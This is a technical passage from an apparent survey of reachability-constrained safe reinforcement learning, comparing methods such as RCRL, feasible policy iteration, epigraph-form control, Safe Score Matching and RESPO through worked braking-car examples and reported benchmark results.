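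Yang and colleagues give a general reason to expect such mistakes. A feasible set learned by a neural network is not necessarily *forward invariant*, meaning an agent that starts inside it may not stay inside. They attribute this to imperfect training, limited data and the network's finite capacity. So in practice the infeasible half also serves as a fallback when the feasible half fails, a role the formal problem doesn't give it.

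The two halves also share a limited amount of data. When an agent learns by acting, a policy that gets better at keeping the rule visits fewer infeasible states, so the agent collects less experience of what to do in them. Starting some episodes in infeasible states gives the agent more of that experience, but less experience in feasible states.

### Starting states and the largest feasible set

The constraint in the split problem applies only to feasible states in which an episode can start. Yu and colleagues prove that if episodes can start in every feasible state, then any policy that satisfies the constraint has the largest possible feasible set.

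Every policy's own feasible set lies within S_f, so the proof only has to show the reverse. Suppose that S₀ contains all of S_f. Then S_f ∩ S₀ is simply S_f, and the constraint becomes

$$V_h^\pi(s)\le 0 \quad \text{for every } s\in S_f .$$

This puts every feasible state in the policy's own feasible set, so the two sets are equal.

This holds even if the policy isn't optimal. At least one such policy always exists, because always taking the safest action satisfies the constraint. The proposition nearly restates the constraint, and the part that matters in practice is the condition on the starting states. The size of the set affects reward as well as safety. Yang and colleagues note that a policy can be optimal only if its own feasible set contains all optimal trajectories, and a larger set is more likely to contain them.

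Now suppose that the car never starts faster than 5 m/s and cannot speed up. The constraint then doesn't cover a car that is 12 m from the line at 10 m/s. The policy may hold its speed there for two steps and cross the line, so this feasible state is outside the policy's own feasible set. Drives from the permitted starting states are still safe, because the guarantee for a starting state also holds for every state along the drive. The uncovered states become dangerous if something outside the model, such as a steep slope or a push from another vehicle, puts the car into one of them.

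Recovery is also weaker when S₀ omits some feasible states. Suppose the car crosses the line by 2 m, reverses into a feasible state outside S₀, and later crosses again by 1.5 m. The second crossing leaves V_h at 2, and no constraint applies to the state where it began, so this policy scores no worse under the objective than one that stays behind the line after reversing. If S₀ contains all feasible states, the constraint rules out the second crossing.

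Because the designer doesn't know the feasible set in advance, training that covers all of it will usually start some episodes in infeasible states too. Yu and colleagues describe the common choice of drawing starting states uniformly from the safe set, which includes every feasible state but also states from which a violation is unavoidable. In the double integrator, only about 42% of the safe states are feasible, so more than half of the episodes would start in an infeasible state. Wider coverage therefore makes training depend more on the infeasible half of the objective.

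In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, a simulated quadrotor must keep its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5 while following a circle. They drew its starting altitude uniformly from 0.25 to 1.75, so about a third of the training episodes began outside the allowed range. They also drew its starting speeds and tilt from fixed ranges, with a sideways speed of at most 1. The constraint applies only to altitude, so a quadrotor that started faster could presumably satisfy it too, and the starting states probably missed part of the feasible set.

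The trained policy committed no violations when started from four stationary positions inside the permitted band, where hovering alone would keep the rule. This supports the feasible half of the objective on paths from those four positions, but it can't show that the policy's feasible set is the largest one. The evaluation also didn't test behaviour from infeasible starting states.

### One policy or two

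Before the split objective, researchers commonly trained or computed two policies and switched between them. Ganai and colleagues describe control methods from 2014 and 2018 that used a learned policy for the task while the safety value indicated enough margin, and otherwise switched to a controller that minimized danger. Those methods computed the safety controller by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with a model of the system.

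Two methods from 2021 brought the pattern into reinforcement learning. According to Yu and colleagues, the agent in Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, first learns to recognize feasible states and then uses this to switch between a task policy and a backup policy. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated racing car to drive from camera images. According to Ganai and colleagues, the car follows a reward-maximizing policy in feasible states and a policy that minimizes V_h in infeasible ones, and each step of experience updates only the policy that was in control.

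Switching can lose reward if the task policy ignores the constraint. Suppose a delivery beyond the line is worth 10 points and another, on a side road before the line, is worth 6. A task policy trained on reward alone steers the car towards the 10-point delivery. At the edge of the feasible set, the safety policy takes over and stops the car at the line, so the car earns nothing. A policy that maximizes reward under the constraint takes the side road and earns 6 points.

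The loss may be smaller if the switch is already active during training, as it is in both 2021 methods. The task policy can then learn to take the side road, because driving at the line earns no reward. Whether it does so depends on how the method assigns credit for what happens after the safety policy takes over.

The separation argument makes the single policy and switching designs look more similar than Yu and colleagues suggest when they present the first as an alternative to the second. Since the halves don't depend on each other in the exact problem, a designer could store them in two networks and still solve the split problem, provided that the task policy takes only actions with Q_h* ≤ 0. Two networks would also keep an update for one half from disturbing the other. Whether the agent maximizes reward under the constraint matters more than the number of networks.

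With a separate safety policy, the agent must decide at every step which policy is in control. It decides using an estimated safety value, which is least reliable near the boundary, where a small error changes which policy is chosen. In the racing method, the user must also choose a tolerance ε for judging whether a state is feasible. Ganai and colleagues argue that methods should avoid tolerances specific to one environment, as well as cost thresholds. A single network doesn't have to switch policies after training, but errors in the safety value will still have influenced the actions it learned.

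Experiments have not yet shown which approach is better. Yu and colleagues compared their method with baselines that use a cost budget, a fixed penalty for violations or one of two kinds of hand-designed safety function, but not with either of the switching methods.

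## Learning the split objective by trial and error

An agent that learns by acting doesn't know at the start which states are feasible, so it cannot look up which half of the split objective applies. Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), the method of Yu and colleagues, therefore trains on the penalized problem from the previous section, in which each state has its own multiplier λ(s), a price on violation, and the policy minimizes

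$$-V^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s).$$

In the simplest form of the method, each update adds ηV_h^π(s) to λ(s), where η is a small step size, and keeps the result between 0 and a cap λ_max. So λ(s) rises while the policy violates the constraint when starting from s, and falls while the policy satisfies it with a margin.

### A price for each state

Suppose again that the car starts 12 m from the line at 10 m/s and earns 1 point for each 0.2-second step at that speed before it brakes fully. Lower scores are better:

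| Steps at full speed | Return | V_h | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | +2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

When the multiplier λ is 0.4, the car's best choice is to keep driving and cross the line. This makes V_h positive, so λ rises. When λ is 0.6, the best choice is to brake immediately, which makes V_h −2, so λ falls. λ approaches 0.5, the rate of one extra point for every two extra metres.

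The correct policy, one step at full speed, is never the only best choice in this table. All three rows tie when λ is exactly 0.5, and on either side of 0.5 the policy jumps to an extreme. This is a small example of the oscillation that multiplier methods are known for. The oscillation disappears if the first step is worth more than later ones. For example, if the first step earned 3 points and each later one earned 1, a single step would be best for every λ between 0.5 and 1.5. V_h would be 0 in that range, so λ would stop changing.

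In many feasible states the rule doesn't interfere with the task. If the car earns its reward by parking 30 m before the line, the reward-maximizing policy has a V_h of −30, λ falls to 0, and reward alone determines the action.

At 8 m, V_h is at least 2 under every policy, so with η = 0.01, λ grows by at least 0.02 per update and reaches a cap of 100 within 5,000 updates.

With a finite cap, the reward term still has some influence, and the policy accepts extra violation whenever the extra return per unit of violation exceeds λ_max. At a cap of 100, the policy will overshoot by another 3 m to make a 500-point delivery, because the added penalty is only 300 points. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so the policy will never accept more than 1 m of avoidable overshoot. It may still accept less, since each centimetre adds only one point of penalty.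 The designer therefore has to choose λ_max to suit the reward scale and the unit of h. Yu and colleagues call for a large value but do not list one in their published settings.

A high multiplier doesn't prove that a state is infeasible, since λ also climbs at 12 m if the car never brakes harder than 2 m/s². The rising λ pushes the policy to brake harder, and λ falls once V_h is negative, but this can be slow. If λ has reached 100 and V_h is −2, λ needs 4,975 updates at η = 0.01 to return to 0.5, and until then the car brakes immediately and earns no reward.

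### Four networks and three speeds

With too many states for a table, RCRL trains four neural networks. The agent acts, stores each step it has experienced, and repeatedly draws stored steps for these updates:

1. The reward critic moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.
2. The safety critic moves Q_h(s, a) towards the discounted worst-case target of Fisac and colleagues, computed for the current policy.
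3. The policy changes its action in the direction that lowers −Q + λQ_h.
4. The multiplier network raises λ(s) where Q_h is positive and lowers it where Q_h is negative.

The split between feasible and infeasible states appears only in the values of λ, since no step classifies the states. One network produces all of these values, so raising λ at 8 m also raises it somewhat at nearby distances.

The formal objective averages over starting states, but these updates use every state the agent has visited, so in practice the constraint also applies to states along its paths. If the car never starts at 12 m and 10 m/s but often passes through that state, the policy still learns to follow the rule there.

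The critics have to learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier λ slowest. Policy updates need critics that describe the policy's present behavior, and updates to λ need to be based on how the policy performs once it has adapted to the current value of λ. If λ changed as fast as the policy, it would respond to violations that the policy was already correcting.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

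Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, training converges to a locally optimal policy for the split problem. No small change to the network's parameters improves such a policy, though a very different policy might be better. The proof analyzes the networks in order of update speed. The critics update fastest, so the policy is effectively fixed while they converge to its values. The policy updates more slowly, so it descends to a local minimum with the critics already converged and the multiplier effectively fixed. The multiplier updates slowest and climbs to a local maximum.

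The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and episodes of bounded length. The critics, policy and multiplier must be smooth functions of their parameters. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent a policy that obeys the rule from every feasible starting state. The paper calls this "strict feasibility", although it requires only V_h ≤ 0 and not a margin.

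The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that learning can cover any distance, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that random errors die out. Each slower step size must also shrink to zero relative to the next faster one. For example, step sizes of 1/k^0.6 for the critics, 1/k^0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier at update k meet these conditions.

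Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet these conditions. States and actions are continuous, the smoothness of neural networks is an open question, and a finite training run cannot have step sizes with an infinite sum. The researchers do limit the size of the gradients and set the learning rates in the required order. On the quadrotor task, the rates start at 0.0001 for the critic, 0.00002 for the policy and 0.0000006 for the multiplier. The critic's rate is five times the policy's at the start, but both end at 0.000001. Their ratio therefore shrinks to 1, while the theorem requires it to grow without limit.

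The argument has two further gaps. It requires a finite set of actions but also differentiates the critics with respect to the action, which requires continuous actions. The safety critic also converges to the discounted value, which can be negative in an infeasible state if the violation is far enough ahead. The theorem describes convergence under idealized conditions, and the case for using RCRL with neural networks rests on experiments.

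### The experiments of 2022

The simulated quadrotor follows a circle of radius 1, centered at height 1, and must keep its height between 0.5 and 1.5. Two thirds of the circle lies outside this band, so perfect tracking would violate the height limits for most of each lap. At each step, the policy receives only the next of 360 waypoints.

Yu and colleagues built five methods on the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, and trained each one five times. The version with the reachability constraint, Reachable Actor Critic (RAC), reached zero violations in its test flights and tracked the circle closely wherever the band allowed. A method with a multiplier on expected total cost and one with a fixed penalty both earned higher returns by leaving the band. A method based on a hand-designed barrier function satisfied the constraint but flew back and forth horizontally. The last method, based on another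 hand-designed function called a "safety index", flew above the upper limit.

The settings of the baselines explain some of these results. The reward subtracted 10 times the squared height error, and the fixed penalty subtracted a further 0.5 × h. At the top of the circle, where the waypoint is at height 2, these two terms make 1.975 the best height. Lowering it to 1.5 would have required a penalty coefficient of 10. The barrier function limited the approach speed to 0.1 times the remaining distance, so a quadrotor in the middle of the band could climb at only 0.05 per unit of time. Both baselines might have done much better with other settings. The results support the paper's claim that such parameters need tuning, but they don't show that well-tuned versions would lose.

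Safety-Gym, the second benchmark, has simulated robots that drive or walk to a goal past obstacles. The policy receives range-sensor readings instead of exact positions, with 76 to 112 numbers per step. Yu and colleagues used a version of RCRL that trains on complete episodes and takes the largest h observed in the rest of an episode as its safety target. On three tasks it had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were comparable to or better than those of the baselines. The violation rates of the methods with hand-designed functions fluctuated near zero without settling there. Yu and colleagues report the results only as learning curves and do not state the number of runs, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

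Safety here refers to the policy's behavior after training. RCRL lets the agent explore up to the boundary of the feasible set, and Yu and colleagues report that this caused more violations early in training. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real quadrotor each one could be a crash.

RAC had a worse problem in a later test by Li and colleagues, who retrained it on a task in which HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, must stay below a speed limit. In two of five runs, the multiplier fell to about zero and the policy then broke the limit at almost every step. The five runs averaged 392 violating steps per 1,000-step episode, with a standard deviation of 536. Two runs near 979 and three near zero would give these figures. Three quarters of the way through training, the figures match a single failed run, so the second seems to have failed late.

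Li and colleagues don't explain why the multiplier λ failed to recover. One possible reason is that the original design keeps λ positive with the softplus function, which is almost flat where its output is near zero. After a long safe period λ may be 0.001, and it then responds to a violation about a thousand times more slowly than it would at a value of several units. This would fit a policy that ran slowly for a while and sped up after λ had collapsed. The test used a reimplementation tuned for a shorter training run than the original settings, so the failure rate may not apply to those settings.

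### Improving the policy region by region

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the multiplier. They argue that its guarantees hold only at the end of training, so reward and violation can fluctuate before then, and that in theory each change to the multiplier requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem again. Their method repeatedly computes the current policy's return, identifies that policy's own feasible set, and improves the policy. Inside the set, it picks the action with the highest return among those that keep the next state in the set. Outside, it picks the action that most reduces a measure of future violation.

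For the car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s², the feasible set at 10 m/s begins 25 m from the line. In the first round, the update outside this set switches the policy to full braking. Starting 12 m from the line, the car now slows to about 3.7 m/s by the time it is about 3.3 m away. The old policy could have stopped it from there, so the car has re-entered the old set. After one round, the feasible set at 10 m/s begins at about 10 m, the true limit at this speed, though harder problems take more rounds.

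For a finite, deterministic problem with exact calculations, Yang and colleagues prove that the set never shrinks, that returns inside it never fall, and that the policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. The first two properties rule out the swings of the multiplier. Trust-region methods have a different problem. They require every intermediate policy to satisfy the final constraint, which an untrained policy can't do, so they stop improving reward until it can. Yang and colleagues' method avoids this because, inside the set, it only requires the policy to keep what it has already achieved.

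This method splits states at the boundary of the current policy's feasible set, while the formal split uses the largest feasible set. The two sets agree at convergence, but early in training the policy ignores reward in many feasible states because it can't yet follow the rule when starting from them. The proofs don't apply directly when the method uses neural networks, though Yang and colleagues report zero violations on low-dimensional tasks and better results than existing methods on high-dimensional ones.

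If the first policy is safe almost nowhere, the set may take a long time to appear. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, address this slow start by adding the goal. They score a policy from each state as

$$F^\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma^{N_g} & \text{if it reaches the goal after } N_g \text{ steps, before any violation,}\\ -\gamma^{N_c} & \text{if it first breaks the rule after } N_c \text{ steps,}\\ 0 & \text{if it does neither.}\end{cases}$$

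The policy maximizes return where F is positive, subject to F staying positive at the next state, and maximizes F everywhere else. At γ = 0.99, reaching the goal in 10 steps scores 0.90 and in 100 steps 0.37, while a crash after 10 steps scores −0.90. Where F is not positive, the agent therefore heads towards the goal or, if it can't reach it, delays the violation. It also spends less time in states that are safe but don't lead to the goal.

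In a simulated car-following task, Qin and colleagues found that a feasible region first appeared after 5,000 training iterations with their method, compared with 75,000 for feasible policy iteration. In a quadrotor task, it appeared after 5,000 and 150,000 iterations, respectively. A region that appears early isn't necessarily accurate. On four Safety-Gym tasks, their method reached near-zero violations, while violations under a cost-budget baseline failed to reach zero or fluctuated strongly.

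The gain depends on having a goal. Car following has no natural finish, so the designers had to invent a goal function, and Qin and colleagues concede that performance depends on how good that function is. Like the reach-avoid value, the score does not account for what happens after the goal.

### A return threshold instead of a multiplier

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep a single auxiliary number but change what it does. Their tasks require a system to settle in a goal region and avoid hazards. They minimize a running task cost, which is the same as maximizing a negative reward. In terms of return, their method asks for the highest threshold R for which

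$$\min_\pi \max\{V_h^\pi(s),\ R - V^\pi(s)\} \le 0.$$

The maximum is at most 0 only if the policy follows the rule and earns at least R. This rewriting is called the *epigraph form* in optimization textbooks.

At 12 m with 1 point per step and R = 1, braking at once gives max{−2, 1} = 1, one step at speed gives max{0, 0} = 0, and two steps give max{2, −1} = 2. Only one step meets the condition. At R = 2 the lowest value is 1, so the car can't earn 2 points safely. The highest attainable threshold is therefore 1, and at this threshold the correct policy is better than both alternatives. With the multiplier, the correct policy could at best tie, at λ = 0.5.

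After the car earns 1 point, the threshold drops by 1, so the policy takes the remaining threshold as an additional input, and the safety recursion from state to state still works. However, the policy then has to learn what to do for a range of thresholds, and a second search has to find the right one.

The threshold's advantage over a Lagrange multiplier is that it never changes the size of a gradient, because it is only added or subtracted inside the maximum. In a Lagrangian, the safety term's effect on the policy update is proportional to λ. If λ reaches 1,000, an error in the safety critic moves the policy 1,000 times as far as it would at λ = 1. Dividing everything by 1 + λ restores the overall size but leaves the reward term with about a thousandth of its weight.

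So and Fan make this argument against multipliers on a cost that is never negative. Such a multiplier can rise but never fall, because later costs can't offset past violations. RCRL's V_h can be negative, so its multiplier can come down in feasible states. The multiplier still can't come down in infeasible states. Because all states share one policy network, an infeasible state whose multiplier has reached the cap can outweigh many feasible states whose multipliers are small.

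The epigraph form also needs care in infeasible states. At 8 m, no threshold satisfies the condition. With R = 0, the car brakes at once, for a value of 2. With R = 5, braking at once gives max{2, 5} = 5, while one step at speed gives the better value of max{4, 4} = 4. A threshold that is too high therefore lets reward affect the choice of action in a state where only safety should matter. To reproduce the infeasible half of the split, the search must use a low threshold instead. So and Fan call their auxiliary number a "cost budget", but it is measured in units of the task, is found by the search, and permits no violations.

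So and Fan tested their method in simulation on systems as large as an F16 fighter jet with a 17-dimensional state. They report that the trained controllers were at least as safe as existing methods and improved stabilization tenfold because they succeeded from many more starting states.

### Safe Score Matching

Li and colleagues use neither a multiplier nor a threshold. Their method, Safe Score Matching, trains a diffusion policy towards a target distribution with one formula for each half of the split:

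$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\alpha Q(s,a)} & s \text{ feasible},\ Q_h(s,a)\le 0,\\ 0 & s \text{ feasible},\ Q_h(s,a)>0,\\ e^{-\beta Q_h(s,a)} & s \text{ infeasible}. \end{cases}$$

The constants α and β determine how strongly the policy prefers better actions. At 8 m, braking at once has a Q_h of 2 and holding speed for one step has a Q_h of 4. With β = 5, the setting used for the control tasks, the target makes braking about 22,000 times as likely as holding speed. Reward doesn't enter that comparison, so there is no cap for it to exceed.

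To decide whether a state is feasible, the algorithm draws one action from the policy, adds seven random variations of it, and checks whether the safety critic gives any of the eight a value of at most 0. If the state is feasible, the algorithm pushes permitted actions towards higher reward; otherwise, it pushes actions towards a lower Q_h. The version for the control tasks also lowers Q_h when the state is feasible but the action isn't. The algorithm uses only the sign of the estimated safety value to choose the objective, which removes both the multiplier's oscillation and its effect on the size of the updates.

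The diffusion policy addresses the separate problem of permitted actions that form two groups with a gap between them, as when a quadrotor can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that produces one average action with random variation around it may put that average in the gap. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the diffusion policy used both routes from nearly the same starting point.

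They compared the methods on two tasks with speed limits, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. CAL and ALGD use multipliers with a budget of 25 violating steps per episode, and ALGD also has a diffusion policy. RESPO, a reachability method for random outcomes, trained for 10 million steps and the others for 1 million. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs:

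| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 2754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| RAC (RCRL) | 5014 ± 3781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 |
| RESPO | 2323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 |
| CAL | 2631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 |
| ALGD | 2695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 |

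Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost on both tasks and varied far less between runs than RAC. The comparison with CAL and ALGD is less direct because both were allowed 25 violations. For these two tasks, Li and colleagues also changed how they trained the diffusion policy, and on HalfCheetah they replaced every positive h with 0.5 in the safety critic's target. The cost still peaked within the first 100,000 steps, so removing the multiplier did not eliminate early violations.

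On the quadrotor and F16 tasks, Safe Score Matching had the best or nearly the best task performance. On the three-dimensional quadrotor and the F16, a larger share of the states it predicted to be safe were actually safe than for any other method. On the two-dimensional quadrotor, whose circle repeatedly approaches the limits, it predicted the fewest states to be safe, and RESPO's predictions were more often correct.

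The method still needs some tuning. On CarGoal, a navigation task, Li and colleagues varied α, β and the overall strength of the updates from a quarter to four times their defaults, and reward stayed between 35.4 and 36.1. The feasibility test was more sensitive to its settings. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, checking 8 candidate actions gave violations in 2.2% of 500 episodes and a mean final distance of 0.32 from the target. Checking 32 removed the violations but raised the distance to 0.45. With 8 candidates and wider random variations, the distance rose to 1.23.

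Another comparison on CarGoal separates the effect of the policy class from that of the split. A conventional policy with a multiplier and a budget of zero had a reward of 29.0 and a cost of 5.7. A diffusion policy with the same kind of multiplier and budget had a reward of 36.3 and a cost of 1.3, while Safe Score Matching had a reward of 36.1 and a cost of 1.0. On this task, nearly all of Safe Score Matching's improvement over the conventional policy came from the diffusion model.

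## What to minimize when a violation cannot be ruled out

In infeasible states, RCRL and Safe Score Matching both minimize V_h. This favors braking hard before the line, but once the car has stopped 2 m past it, V_h is 2 whether the car reverses or stays put. The same problem remains all the way back to the line. At 1.5 m past the line, V_h is 1.5 under any policy that takes the car no farther past it, so a car that happens to start reversing gains nothing by continuing.

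The 2019 discount doesn't break the tie. If the car never goes deeper than 2 m, the backup mixes two terms that both equal 2, so the result is also 2.

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) instead minimize V_c, the expected total discounted cost from a state. A cost budget limits this same quantity.

Let the cost be the number of metres over the line, and suppose that the car can reverse by 0.5 m per step. If its reverse gear has failed, it can only get back by driving a loop, which keeps it 6 m past the line for ten steps. The three options compare as follows:

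| Option from 2 m past the line | Worst violation | Total cost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 2 | 200 |
| Reverse | 2 | 5 |
| Drive the loop | 6 | 59 |

By total cost, reversing and taking the loop are both better than staying over the line. By worst violation, reversing is no better than staying and the loop is worse, so a car without a reverse gear would stay over the line forever. A designer could use total cost only to break ties between policies with the same worst violation, which would make the car reverse but would still keep it from taking the loop.

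Total cost has the opposite weakness. In the earlier comparison, going 3 m over the line for one step has a lower total cost than going 2 m over for ten steps, 3 against 20, but it causes a crash if there is a wall 2.5 m past the line. Squaring the depth still gives the deeper violation the lower cost, 9 against 40. The shallower violation has the lower cost only once the depth is raised to the sixth power, at 640 against 729. A designer who knows about the wall can add a large cost for reaching it, but minimizing the worst violation selects the shallower option without that knowledge.

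Discounting also makes a late violation count less than an early one. At γ = 0.99, a single 3 m violation at least 41 steps from now counts less than a single 2 m violation now. The undiscounted V_h does not depend on when violations occur.

The choice of what to minimize depends on how a violation causes harm. Minimizing the worst violation suits harm that depends on the violation's peak, such as the force of an impact. Minimizing the total cost suits harm that accumulates, such as overheating, and tasks in which the agent has to return to normal operation.

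### The case for total cost

Ganai and colleagues, who call their method Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), make three criticisms of RCRL's objective for infeasible states. The first is that V_h gives a weak learning signal. Suppose a path violates the constraint three times, at depths of 1, 4 and 1 m. If the policy learns to avoid the first violation, V_h at the start of the path remains 4, while the undiscounted total falls from 6 to 5. At states before the 4 m violation, V_h improves only if that peak is reduced.

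Their second criticism is that V_h allows any number of violations smaller than the worst one. A policy that goes 4 m over the line once can go 3.9 m over it a thousand more times without raising V_h. The third is that the objective does not ensure a return to the feasible set, even where one is possible. Both criticisms apply to the objective itself, so more accurate training would not resolve them.

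For deterministic outcomes, Ganai and colleagues keep the form of the split and replace V_h with V_c in both halves:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V^\pi(s)\,(1-\phi^*(s)) - V_c^\pi(s)\,\phi^*(s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(s)=0\ \text{ for every } s\in S_f\cap S_0 .$$

Here φ* is 0 in a feasible state and 1 in an infeasible one. For feasible states, the objective still imposes the same hard constraint as a budget of zero, because V_c = 0 rules out any violation.

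The replacement has a drawback in feasible states, because V_c does not reflect a shrinking safety margin. RESPO also enforces the constraint with a multiplier that can increase but never decrease, the defect that So and Fan described.

### What the recovery guarantee requires

RESPO's main theoretical advantage is a proposition about re-entering the feasible set. Suppose outcomes are deterministic, the horizon is infinite, and some policy can get from state s into its own feasible set in finitely many steps. Then, for every discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy also reaches its own feasible set in finitely many steps, at the lowest possible total cost.

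Ganai and colleagues give the intuition in their 2024 survey. Without discounting, an agent that returns to the feasible set for good has a finite total violation, because it eventually stops violating the constraint. An agent that never enters the set keeps adding violations, so its total is infinite. Any path that returns for good therefore has a smaller total than never returning.

With discounting, both totals are finite, so staying past the line can have the lower total. At γ = 0.95, staying 2 m past the line forever gives a total of 40 and the loop gives about 48, so the optimal policy is to stay. The loop has the lower total once γ exceeds about 0.96.

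The proof bounds the two totals. Let c_max be the largest possible cost of a step, c_min the smallest cost above zero, n the number of steps before the agent is back, and w the longest wait between violations if it never gets back. Returning costs at most

$$c_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma},$$

and never returning costs at least

$$c_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^{w}}{1-\gamma^{w}} .$$

As γ approaches 1, the first bound approaches n × c_max while the second grows without limit. For γ near 1, recovery is therefore certain if, roughly,

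$$1-\gamma < \frac{c_{\min}}{c_{\max}\,n\,w}.$$

This condition can require a γ very close to 1. If the largest cost is ten times the smallest, recovery takes 50 steps and violations are at most five steps apart, γ has to be about 0.9996. Ganai and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still be optimal at 0.99 in such a case, though the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

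The proof assumes that there is a smallest positive cost, which is easy to miss, and a cost in metres has none. For example, a car that can only halve its distance to the line at each step never gets back across it. Its depths of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on add up to 4 without discounting, and its total cost is lower than the loop's at every γ. This failure is mostly harmless because the violation shrinks towards zero, and using a cost of 1 per violating step avoids it.

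The wait w must also have an upper limit. Ganai and colleagues argue that it is finite because an agent outside the feasible set cannot go forever without a violation. That makes each wait finite, but the waits could still have no common upper limit. With finitely many states, a fixed deterministic policy eventually repeats its path, which caps the wait, but a continuous problem needs a separate argument.

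The result also depends on the infinite horizon. If an episode ends after N more steps, the undiscounted total is about 2N for staying and about 60 for the loop, so staying is better when fewer than 30 steps remain.

Where the proposition holds, it also removes the weakness described earlier, that a car could reverse behind the line and cross it again by a smaller amount without affecting V_h. A second crossing adds to the total, so a policy with the lowest total avoids one if possible.

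Ganai and colleagues illustrate recovery with the double integrator, the body on a track that Yu and colleagues had used. They started RESPO and RCRL from safe but infeasible states. Only RESPO's policy brought the body back into the feasible set. They had given every violation a value of 1, however large it was, so the worst violation from any infeasible state was the same under every policy, and RCRL's objective for infeasible states could not be reduced.

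A graded h would have been a fairer test. From position 4 at speed 2, with the limit at 5, full braking stops the body at position 8, 3 past the limit. Minimizing a graded V_h favors braking that hard. It still does not favor returning within the limit afterwards, so the recovery problem would remain, but the policy would behave better before the peak than it did in the demonstration.

Despite the argument for total cost, some methods still minimize the worst violation. *FAITH* (2026) minimizes "peak harm" outside the feasible set. Li and colleagues also kept worst violation for Safe Score Matching, and state that their objective for infeasible states is "not a recovery guarantee". One practical advantage of using worst violation is that a single learned function can both classify states as feasible or infeasible and rank actions, while RESPO must learn a separate function for each.

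### When the same action can have different results

Everything up to this point has assumed deterministic outcomes. On an icy road, the same braking can lead to different next states, and the safety recursion then has to combine several values. Suppose h is −1 now, and the next state has a safety value of −1 with probability 0.9 and +1 with probability 0.1. Averaging gives

$$0.9\times(-1) + 0.1\times 1 = -0.8 .$$

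The result is negative, so the backup marks the state as feasible despite a 10% risk of violation. Even if the bad outcome had a value of +8, the average would be −0.1 and the label would not change. A safety margin of 1 m in the other 90% of outcomes can offset a 10% chance of any violation up to 9 m.

Setting every negative h to 0 stops the margin from offsetting the violation, and the average in the first case becomes +0.1. But then a state is feasible only if the chance of a violation is exactly zero, so a car that could stay behind the line with probability 99.99% would be in an infeasible state. In many random environments hardly any state would be feasible, which is why Ganai and colleagues reject a yes-or-no label as impractical.

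The classical alternative is to assume that the worst disturbance always happens. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) object in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* that this assumption is very conservative when disturbances aren't adversarial, and that it can't handle unbounded disturbances such as Gaussian noise.

RESPO replaces the label with a probability. For a policy π, the *reachability estimation function* is

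$$\phi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\ge 0}\mathbb{1}_{h(s_t)>0}\Big],$$

where the indicator is 1 at a step that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The maximum along one path is 1 if the path contains any violation, so its average over paths is the probability of at least one violation. It follows the recursion

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb{1}_{h(s)>0},\ \mathbb{E}\,\phi^\pi(s')\big\}.$$

Averaging is valid here because the average of zeros and ones is a probability, and no negative margin can cancel a violation. If the car faces a 10% risk on each of two consecutive steps and none afterwards, φ is 0.1 before the second step and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 before the first step.

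In the 2023 paper, Ganai and colleagues define the optimal version, φ*, as the violation probability of a policy with the lowest expected total cost, which may not be the lowest achievable probability. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of a 20 m violation, for an expected cost of 2, and another has a 50% chance of a 1 m violation, for an expected cost of 0.5. The second action has the lower expected cost, so φ* is 0.5. In the 2024 survey, φ* is instead the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve, which would be 0.1 here.

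### Blending the two objectives

When φ* is between 0 and 1, RESPO's objective keeps its form but weights reward by 1 − φ* and total cost by φ* instead of switching between them. The constraint becomes that V_c is 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s). Taken literally, this makes little sense, because V_c is an average. It can be read as requiring a single run from s to be free of violations with probability 1 − φ*(s), so the policy may not have violations in a larger share of runs than the safest policy does.

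During training, a network p(s) estimates φ*, and the policy minimizes

$$\big[-V^\pi(s)+\lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big]\,(1-p(s)) + V_c^\pi(s)\,p(s).$$

Dividing by 1 − p shows the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward:

$$\lambda + \frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)} .$$

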